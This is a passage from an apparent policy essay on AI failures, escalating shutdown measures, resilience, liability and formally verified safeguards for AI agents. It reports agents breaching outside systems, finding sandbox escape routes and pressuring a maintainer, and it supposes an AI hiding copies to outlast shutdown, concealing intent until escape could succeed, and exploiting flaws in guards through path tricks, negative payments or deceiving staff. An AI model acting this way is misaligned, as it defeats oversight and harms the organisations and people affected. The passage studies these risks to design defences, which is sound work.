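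So far these are mostly intentions. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. Even a legal deadline may not be enough. Auditors found that between 2019 and 2025 Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed privacy breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

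### Responding to a loss of control

The payment company can stop its agent with a switch. An AI system that has copied itself to other people's computers, or that runs services a country depends on, would be much harder to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for such cases. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

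When people can still regain control, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against their efforts to stop it. If it isn't, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. For example, stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

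Gruetzemacher recommends that officials respond to an AI that resists with increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The measures fall into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class of measure | If the AI resists | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic off switches, limits on the rate of decisions, human approval |
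| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

If officials contain the AI but reconnect the networks while copies of it survive, they will have to contain it again. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when the emergency measures end. Officials could prevent this by leaving the networks off indefinitely or replacing the equipment, but either would be extraordinarily expensive.

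Class 2 measures could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests using a class of measure only when the incident would do at least about as much damage as the measure itself. Uncertainty raises that threshold. Suppose a shutdown would cost 100 billion dollars and would certainly work, but officials think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost only if the incident would otherwise cost more than a trillion dollars.

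Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps containment possible however capable the AI becomes. For example, robots could need regular cryptographic permission from computers under human control, with hardware that stops them if the permission does not arrive. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a network. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system cannot get around.

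The other kind helps society survive the response. If food stocks and backup power halved the cost of the shutdown to 50 billion dollars, the threshold in the example would fall to 500 billion, and officials could act on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI planning to seize control might also be deterred if it expected officials to act. Deterrence depends on the AI weighing its chances that way, which nobody can count on.

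The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tried it on a real incident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that the framework doesn't work out the international coordination needed for an AI spread across several countries. It also leaves out detection, which took up most of the delay in the Medicare case. An escalation plan is of little use in the weeks before anyone notices the problem. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, but also says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

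### Adapting society to AI

Some researchers would make resilience a main part of AI policy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, holding fixed how widely it has spread. It argues that controlling who can build or use a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

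Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying their effects. Suppose fraudsters use AI to imitate a manager's voice and ask a clerk for an urgent payment. Criminal penalties may deter some of them, which is avoidance. The clerk can defend the company by calling the manager back on a known number. If the clerk pays anyway, the bank may be able to remedy the harm by recalling the money. None of these measures requires anyone to know which AI model the fraudsters used. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, which can give society more time to adapt.

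Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical of restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everybody then depends on the same few companies and a failure at one of them can affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can prevent its own misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, whereas a mail filter can check the sender and the links. Better filters, security and public health are useful against human attackers too, so they are worth having even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. (Software with proofs that it lacks certain flaws would be another source of resilience.)

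The case for resilience depends partly on how long institutions have to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology doesn't. Critics who expect AI to speed up its own development think the important changes could come within a few years. They can also point to harms for which defence is inherently slower than attack. A new virus, for example, can spread around the world before anyone has made enough vaccine. Supporters of resilience can reply that restrictions also take a long time to agree on, and fail completely once somebody gets around them.

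Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. AI agents broke into organisations that had no part in testing them, so those organisations would have benefited from stronger defences whatever the developers did. But an agency in a rich country, with a round-the-clock security centre, did not notice a breach that Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated". Smaller organisations will probably adapt more slowly.

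Resilience also shifts costs to potential victims. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites against agents, including agents run by criminals. This may be good advice, but the organisations would be paying for protection against a risk that developers created. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that many different actors could cause, because no developer could prevent all of them. It is weaker when one company's test causes the harm and the company could have disconnected the agent.

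### Liability and insurance

Liability can move the cost of a failure from the victim to whoever caused it. If the payment company must compensate a supplier for every mistaken refusal, it has a reason to prevent mistakes that would otherwise cost it nothing. Unlike a detailed safety rule, liability also lets the company choose the cheapest way to prevent them.

This works only if the victim discovers the harm, can prove who caused it, and has a legal claim. The Medicare case did not meet most of these conditions. Services Australia did not discover the breach, and the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. The review proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their AI models.

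Liability can also slow detection, because a company that expects to pay for an incident has a reason not to look for or report it. The Australian government apparently intends to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That would reduce the incentive to hide incidents, but it would also somewhat reduce the incentive to prevent them.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a company with $10 million causes $1 billion of harm, the victims receive at most 1% of their losses. The company therefore has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 million or $1 billion. Mandatory insurance can help, because the insurer has more money and may demand safeguards before it sells a policy.

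Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of losing a million dollars in a year. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and 20 million dollars would cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. If the companies all use the same AI model and would suffer the loss together, the average is still 10 million dollars a year, but in one year out of 100 the insurer needs a billion. Insurers also need past claims to set a price, and there are none for a new model.

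Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its AI agent. Specialist cover for AI errors has been growing. Munich Re has for years insured the performance of AI systems that it assesses beforehand, and Armilla began to offer cover for AI malfunctions through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Such policies have payout limits, so they are better suited to a business's losses from a faulty chatbot than to society's losses from a catastrophe.

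The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts deal with uninsurable risks by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a company's practice causes a minor accident once in 100 years on average, and each year has a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster that costs 10 billion dollars. The disaster adds 10,000 dollars a year to the expected harm. To make the company bear this cost in advance, a court would add a million dollars to the damages for each minor accident. The proposal makes sense in principle, but the court would need a credible estimate of the disaster's probability, and the limits of testing make such estimates hard to defend. It would also have no effect on a practice that causes no minor accidents before the disaster.

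### Harms that nobody can reverse

The main objection to relying on recovery is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. This objection is more serious for some kinds of harm than for others.

A mistaken payment is usually reversible, and so is a changed record if somebody kept a copy. A data leak is only partly reversible, because the victim can change a stolen password but cannot make a leaked medical history private again. A developer whose AI model is stolen cannot be sure of recovering every copy. Deaths are irreversible, even when society as a whole recovers. A permanent loss of control over AI, or a pandemic severe enough to end civilisation, would leave nobody able to repair the damage or apply the lesson.

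In the model, these harms belong to U. Fast detection still helps if it comes before the irreversible step, such as the release of a virus. After that step, no effort can reduce U, which strengthens the case for spending on prevention.

Small failures can provide a warning if large ones have the same causes and are much rarer. Suppose only one in 1,000 failures is catastrophic, and developers need to see ten before they understand and fix the cause. The chance of a catastrophe among those ten is about 1%. If one in three is catastrophic, the chance is about 98%. So trial and error can be a reasonable way to learn how to prevent mistaken payments, but not engineered pandemics.

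The warning also has to reach people who can use it. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, in an incident that closely resembled the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. If the company had recognised and disclosed it when it happened, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were using outside websites to communicate.

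Investigations can also be too narrow. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's (2026) account of their report. This included many of the key events but not the earlier signs. Disclosed incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how often agents fail. OpenAI says that its reports of individual cases do not show how common such behaviour is, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

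Some disasters may give no warning. A new model may be able to do something earlier models could not, so their failures would not reveal the danger. An AI that wanted to escape human control might also behave well until it expected to succeed. In that case, a long record without incidents would not be reassuring.

Resilience might make such an AI reveal itself sooner. Gruetzemacher suggests that if the easiest routes to taking control are closed, a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take a large risk and act anyway. A failed attempt would give people a warning they would otherwise lack. But the defences would have to hold the first time, against an AI whose full abilities nobody has seen.

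## Proving the safeguard instead of the AI

Nobody can learn by trial and error whether a defence will hold the first time it meets an AI of unknown ability. A proof could help, but researchers can't yet prove much about a large AI model. The software around the model is easier to verify because it is ordinary code, often short, and engineers can state exactly what it must do. Some researchers therefore propose verifying the safeguard that mitigates the AI's failures instead of the AI itself.

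### An AI that might do anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to agentic frameworks, the programs that connect a language model to its tools. When the payment agent decides to pay an invoice, the model only produces text. The framework turns that text into an action, such as a payment with an account number and an amount, and carries it out. Moon and Varshney prove properties of the framework and assume nothing about the model. Their proof treats the model as an unknown procedure that may return any action the framework accepts, with any values filled in.

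Suppose the payment company wants to enforce its daily limit of 200,000 dollars. The framework keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the total over the limit. The proof has two steps:

- At the start of the day the total is zero, which is within the limit.
- If the total is within the limit before an action, it is also within the limit afterwards, because a refused payment leaves it unchanged and the framework makes a payment only after checking the new total.

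The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of actions. The proof does not depend on why the AI chose an action, so it would also hold for a far more capable AI, as long as that AI had to act through the same framework.

Moon and Varshney's general theorem concerns two models of a framework. One is a simple description of what the framework may do, and the other describes how its code works step by step. The theorem has two conditions:

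- The simple description obeys the safety policy whatever actions arrive.
- Every step the code can take matches a step in the simple description, with the same action and a corresponding outside effect, and the match is close enough that if the description obeys the policy, so does the code.

If both conditions hold, the modelled code obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The verification language Dafny checks the conditions and the proof. A corollary extends the result to the running program, provided the model includes every effect the program can have on the outside world.

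Moon and Varshney call this last requirement effect exclusivity. If the payment agent can also run commands on the company's server, it may be able to send a payment order straight to the bank, and the running total will never include that payment. The shared software service in OpenAI's sandboxes was an unguarded route of this kind.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the AI can use it to do almost anything, even though every command passes through the framework as required.

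### What the proof of PocketFlow covers

To try out the method, Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework that its developer advertises as only 100 lines long. They proved that, whatever the AI requests,

- the framework reads only files in a chosen folder,
- it calls only tools on an approved list, and
- it stops after a set number of steps.

They then used Dafny to translate the verified code into Python and sent the resulting program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. It recorded only the permitted ones. They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agentic framework.

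The rule about files is weaker than it sounds. Dafny checked only that each file's path begins with the name of the chosen folder. Two dots in a path usually mean "go up one folder", so the path "/work/../payroll" begins with "/work" but leads to the payroll folder. Unless some other code resolves such paths first, an agent could read the payroll without breaking the proved rule.

The rule belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold in the real world but is not itself proved. For PocketFlow, the trusted base consists of

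- the safety policy,
- the definitions that match the code's states and effects to those in the simple description,
- the assumption that no effect bypasses the framework,
- the code that turns the model's output into an action, and
- Dafny's own verifier and compiler.

This list does not include the AI, its training or its instructions. The proof also does not cover timing, concurrent operations, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running a verified framework inside a sandbox. They don't expect the sandbox to be flawless either, and cite a serious flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

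### A tested AI behind a guard that may be perfect

Since the trusted base may contain mistakes, a careful company would treat its guard as only probably correct. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to calculate with that probability.

Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so somebody might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

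Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. The two together can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

chance of system failure ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

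Two merely reliable safeguards tend to fail in the same situations, so multiplying their failure probabilities is usually a mistake. But whether B is perfect does not vary with the situation. According to Littlewood and Rushby, learning that B is imperfect does not help an assessor predict whether A will fail on a particular demand, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

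An assessor's estimates of the two probabilities may still be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding an allowance for common causes. With an allowance of 1 in 100,000, the total in their example comes to about 2 in 100,000. The total can't fall below the allowance. If A's failure probability and B's chance of imperfection both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

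The same product applies when B monitors A's actions, as a guard does. The payment agent's 30,000 clean test actions give 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineers are also 90% confident that the chance of a flaw in the guard is below 1 in 100. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The doubts here are 5% and 10%, so the company can be 85% confident that fewer than 1 action in a million leads to a harm the guard is meant to prevent. To reach the same conclusion by testing the agent and guard together, it would need about 1.9 million clean actions.

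### An AI that looks for flaws in the guard

The product is valid only if a flaw in B does not make A more likely to fail. This assumption is reasonable for reactor software, which does not search for weaknesses in its backup, but an AI agent might do so.

Suppose the agent behaves well as long as the guard is sound, but exploits any flaw it can find. It is then almost certain to fail whenever the guard has such a flaw, however well it did in tests. The limit on the probability of system failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that the guard is imperfect. If the agent would find only half of the possible flaws, the limit would be about 1 in 200.

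The figure also now means something different. A limit of 1 in 100 means there is a 99% chance that the guard always works and a 1% chance that it has a flaw and will stop protecting the company once the agent finds it. It does not mean that one action in every hundred does harm.

An agent can behave like this without a hidden plan. If it tries another route whenever it is blocked, it will tend to find flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An agent trained with the guard in place could also learn by trial and error which harmful actions get through.

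Containment verification avoids the problem of independence because it doesn't rely on the AI to behave well. The remaining risk is a flaw in the trusted base, again put at 1 in 100. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for the chance that a carefully verified system is imperfect. The more a company suspects that its AI would exploit such a flaw, the less it gains from testing the AI and the more it gains from improving the safeguard.

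The company can also keep a record of refused actions. An agent that searches for a flaw by trial and error will probably be refused many times first, which gives staff a chance to notice. The record won't help if the agent can find the flaw by reading the guard's code.

### How verified software has held up under attack

The best-known trial of this approach was HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, to protect vehicles from hackers. It relied heavily on seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system, and one of its jobs is to isolate other programs from each other.

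*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the seL4 microkernel had about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11, and the team spent nine more on improving its tools. seL4 was still nearly as fast as a similar unverified microkernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between two programs, compared with 206.

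In HACMS, professional hackers attacked a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. They had the source code, all the design documents and, in most of the tests, six weeks.

| Stage | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | Attack the quadcopter by radio | They took control of it in flight |
| End of phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | They could not break in |
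| End of phase 2 | Also run any code they liked in one part of the onboard computer | They destroyed the camera software there but could not affect the flight |
| End of phase 3 | Plant malicious software through a maintenance worker or a camera supplier | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

The test at the end of phase 2 most closely resembles containing an AI. The attackers fully controlled one unverified component, and seL4 kept them inside it. The engineers did not need to know what the attackers would try.

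Later reports are also favourable, though they come largely from people involved in the work. DARPA (2025) says that a final attack on the helicopter, in flight with two test pilots aboard, failed and that nobody has hacked the system since. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021) reports on the seL4 project's mailing list that they failed too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got into a conventional quadcopter through its video camera, replaced the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

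These results show that a verified safeguard can withstand skilled attackers who know how it works, but they do not establish its failure rate. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the vehicle. Its proofs about the radio link covered only messages that reached the quadcopter, so they did not rule out jamming.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its users. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols themselves.

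Many of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. One server was designed on the assumption that a request would always arrive in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in two. It also let a user hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. A flaw in one of the tools could make it accept incorrect programs as verified. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a payment system fully verified against it could pay the same invoice twice.

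A similar pattern appeared in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor). Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The project found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

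Proof seems to work very well where it applies, and most of the remaining risk lies in the trusted base. Testing is therefore more efficient, because it can focus there. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing tool they built for those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

PocketFlow's trusted base is open to the same kinds of mistake. Its proof follows a style developed for one of the three programs that Fonseca and colleagues studied, and it depends on a small piece of unproved code that turns the model's text into an action. The safety policy still holds if this code parses the text incorrectly, because the proof covers every action, but the proof would no longer protect anything if an attacker could make the code run commands.

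### Proofs written by AI

Few companies would pay to prove their safeguards correct if the work took 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code, but AI may change that. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write the specification, the model of the code and the proof for PocketFlow. They ran the process four times, on two example agents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

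This evidence is encouraging but limited. Four runs on a tiny framework do not show whether the models could complete a proof of something as large as seL4, or what it would cost.

Dafny checks the proofs, whoever wrote them, but it can't check whether a specification matches what people meant. Moon and Varshney tried to catch bad specifications automatically by deliberately damaging each proof and requiring Dafny to reject the damaged version. If Dafny accepts the damaged version, the proof probably establishes very little.

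A proof of one worthless safety rule still passed all the checks. The example agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had a place for tool calls and none for documents. The AI left the record of tool calls empty and proved that every call in it was approved. This was trivially true because the record contained no calls, and the proof did not limit which documents the agent could read.

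This happened when the AI could see the program's code while writing the specification. In the runs where Moon and Varshney hid the code, the AI recorded the documents in the space for tool calls, and the rule had real content. Hiding the code also reduced token use. The precaution is promising, but they compared the two approaches on only one example agent.

People make such mistakes too. Suppose the engineers proving the daily limit forget to rule out negative payments. The agent orders a payment of minus 100,000 dollars. The bank rejects it, but the framework has already lowered its running total by that amount. The agent can now pay out 300,000 dollars in a day while the recorded total never exceeds 200,000. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the recorded total, and the engineers wanted to limit the money actually paid out.

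A guard can also cause harm by doing exactly what its specification requires, and proving that it meets the specification would not prevent that harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

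If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the scarce skill will be deciding what to prove. For a rule such as the daily limit, a few people can read the specification and argue about what it leaves out. They would probably struggle to review thousands of specifications written by AI, especially if they did not trust the AI to point out the gaps.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

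By late November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning track, which would have paid a team to develop AI specially suited to this kind of work. It made the decision shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

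In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann explains that the 18 million pounds set aside for this track went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. A second reason she gives for the new direction is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

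The new plan begins with cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be made secure. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. ARIA hopes AI will now make such work faster and cheaper. The tools will be open source, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

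A gatekeeper protects society only if the developers of powerful AI agree to use one or governments compel them to, but a verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even from an AI whose developer ignores every safety rule. ARIA gives up some of the original ambition, though, because a firewall does nothing about harms that don't involve breaking into a computer.

The change reflects a judgement about politics and the pace of AI more than a finding that gatekeepers cannot work. Ammann acknowledges that the new plan is also uncertain, because how much AI can help with proofs still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications as proofs become easier to produce, so part of the programme helps people write and check them.

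### Harm through permitted actions

A proved safeguard stops only the actions its policy forbids. Moon and Varshney say that their method does not cover deception, manipulation or false statements, because those depend on what the AI's words mean.

Suppose the company has proved that its agent pays only accounts on an approved list and stays within the daily limit. The agent is also allowed to send emails, and it writes to a clerk that a supplier has changed banks. The clerk adds the new account to the list. The agent then pays that account up to 200,000 dollars a day without breaking any rule, and the proof is still valid. The agent that tried to pressure a software maintainer during AISI's exercise was also relying on a person to do what it could not do itself.

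The company could restrict the agent to a few fixed messages, such as "payment sent" and "order number missing". The agent could then no longer invent a story about a new bank account, but it also couldn't answer a supplier's question. This restriction wouldn't work for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, because the chatbot has to write its own answers. A proven safeguard could stop it from reading private files, but not from giving bad advice.

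The value of a proved safeguard therefore depends on how much of the risk its policy covers. Suppose payments to unapproved accounts cause 40% of the payment agent's expected yearly loss of $36,500. A perfect guard against them would still leave an expected loss of $21,900. If the agent were trying to do harm, even this estimate would be too low, because the agent would try something else when it could not pay an unapproved account.

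## How to divide effort between the two

The payment company must decide whether to spend its next thousand dollars on finding and repairing faults in the agent or on improving the safeguards that deal with the agent's failures. Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a possible loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Replacing the old wiring in a house is self-protection against fire, while buying a fire extinguisher is self-insurance.

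### A model of the choice

Let v be what the company spends in a year on verification and the repairs it prompts, since verification alone leaves the agent as it was. Let m be what it spends on mitigation. The company wants to minimise

total cost = p(v) × L(m) + v + m.

Here p(v) is the failure probability per action, which falls as v rises. L(m) stands for all the other factors in the formula for expected loss, N × q × L, and falls as m rises. (Economists would class a guard as self-protection, because it makes a loss less likely. Counting it under m doesn't change the arithmetic.)

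Spending on either verification or mitigation makes the other less valuable. A little more verification reduces the expected loss by the fall in p times L(m), so it helps less if mitigation has already reduced L(m). Mitigation likewise helps less if failures are already rare. In *The Problem of the Uninsured*, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) prove the related result that, for a given amount of ordinary insurance, someone who does more self-protection will want to do less self-insurance, and vice versa.

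Suppose that, in thousands of dollars a year,

total cost = 100 / ((1 + v)(1 + m)) + v + m.

A company that spends nothing on mitigation or verification loses 100,000 dollars a year on average. Spending its first 1,000 dollars on mitigation would halve that loss, saving 50,000 dollars. If it had already spent 9,000 dollars on verification, its expected loss would be 10,000 dollars, and the same mitigation would save 5,000.

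That is still five times what it costs, so a company that spends only on verification is wasting money. Its lowest possible total cost with verification alone is 19,000 dollars, which includes 9,000 spent on verification. To find the best split, the company increases each kind of spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. This requires (1 + v)²(1 + m) = 100 and (1 + v)(1 + m)² = 100, so v and m are equal and (1 + v)³ = 100. The company should spend about 3,640 dollars on each, for a total cost of about 11,900 dollars.

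The model counts only the average loss, but a company that could not survive a large loss should favour measures that make losses smaller. Suppose it has a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100,000 dollars. Halving the chance and halving the loss both reduce the expected loss from 10,000 to 5,000 dollars, but only halving the loss rules out losing 100,000 dollars at once. According to Ehrlich and Yin, people who dislike risk should therefore demand a bigger cut in expected loss from their last dollar of self-protection (making a loss less likely) than from their last dollar of self-insurance (making it smaller).

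### When one side should get everything

An even split is best in this example only because the two kinds of spending are equally effective. If a thousand dollars of verification achieved only what 250 dollars did before, the 1 + v in the formula would become 1 + v/4.

| Effectiveness of verification compared with mitigation | Best spending on verification | Best spending on mitigation | Total cost |
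|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $3,640 | $3,640 | $11,900 |
| A quarter | $3,370 | $6,370 | $17,100 |
| A tenth or less | nothing | $9,000 | $19,000 |

In the last row, mitigation has already cut the expected loss to 10,000 dollars, and a dollar spent on verification would save at most a dollar. The same would be true of mitigation if it were the less effective of the two.

Returns also matter. So far each extra thousand dollars has achieved less than the one before. Suppose instead that every thousand dollars of verification removes a tenth of the original failure probability, and every thousand dollars of mitigation removes a tenth of the original L(m), until nothing is left. Then

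total cost = (10 − v)(10 − m) + v + m.

If the company divides 10,000 dollars evenly between verification and mitigation, it halves both factors. The expected loss is then 25,000 dollars, for a total cost of 35,000. If it puts all 10,000 into either one, it has no losses, and the total cost is 10,000.

Nobody can remove every failure this way, but some safety work is useful mainly when it is complete. A sandbox with one of its two internet connections closed may be hardly better than one with both open. A proof that covers half the ways an agent can send money has a similar weakness. It makes sense to finish one piece of such work before starting another.

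Peter notes in *The Self-Protection Problem* (2025) that even the simplest model of self-protection may lack the regular shape that makes the best budget easy to find. A company that adjusts its spending a little at a time may therefore settle on a budget that only a large change would improve.

### Repairing faults as they appear

The company can also repair faults that appear only after deployment. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) works out how much such repairs could contribute to safety. Aircraft perform far better than tests can show. Realistic testing might show that a flight system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. If each airliner had 100 systems that failed that often, and every failure were fatal, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had about 40 accidents a year from all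 causes.

Bishop's explanation starts with a single fault. When it causes a failure, engineers have some chance of diagnosing the fault and repairing it correctly. If they don't succeed, the fault will eventually cause another failure and they can try again. With a 1 in 10 chance of success each time, they should expect ten failures before the fault is gone. In general,

expected accidents over the system's lifetime ≤ F × a / s,

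where F is the number of dangerous faults, a is the chance that a dangerous failure causes an accident, and s is the chance that engineers fix the fault after a failure.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A fault that causes frequent failures does its damage sooner, but engineers also get their chances to repair it sooner. The limit therefore holds even if testers have misjudged the failure rate, for example because the specification was wrong, as long as F includes faults in the specification.

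The result depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone stops using the system while engineers attempt a repair, that each attempt has the same chance of success no matter how many earlier attempts have failed, and that repairs don't introduce new faults.

In Bishop's example, a flight system has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 1 in 10 chance of fixing it after each failure, and 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals are 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, however many aircraft use the system. If aircraft keep flying during repairs, the failure rate also affects the totals. With one failure per 10,000 hours, ten new units a month and a three-month delay for each repair, the totals rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

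Bishop calculates that, over five years of sales, this comes to at most 1.3 accidents in a billion hours of use, compared with 100 if nobody repaired the fault. He appears to have counted twice as many hours as his formula for the fleet's growth gives, so the figure should be about 2.7. Neither figure is far from aviation's target of less than one in a billion, a level of reliability that testing alone could never demonstrate for this software.

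The formula includes a third option for spending money, which is diagnosis and repair. Removing nine tenths of the faults, preventing nine tenths of the accidents, or making a successful repair ten times as likely would each have the same effect. Bishop suggests that sending more data to an aircraft's flight recorder might cost less than finding more faults in advance. The equivalent for the payment agent is a detailed record of what it read and did before each error.

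Early users face a higher risk than the average, because they fly with the fault before anyone has repaired it. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this type of argument, but he thought they might accept it in support of a claim that the critical software has no faults. In his example, even if that claim were wrong, the software would still have about a 98% chance of never causing an accident.

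The model is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how to count the faults in a neural network, and retraining that corrects one mistake can create another. Frequent updates also weaken the limit. Suppose the payment agent has five dangerous faults, half of all repairs succeed, and 1 failure in 100 escapes the safeguards. The limit is then 5 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.1 escaped failures in total, even if the agent runs for decades. But if the company replaces the agent every 90 days and each new version has five new faults, the limit rises to about 0.4 escaped failures a year, which is more than the 0.365 the company expected without any repairs.

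### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof that a program has no dangerous faults would make F zero and seems to remove the need for mitigation. The proof may depend on a false assumption, however, and for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the risk in the proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take it into account. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

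P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

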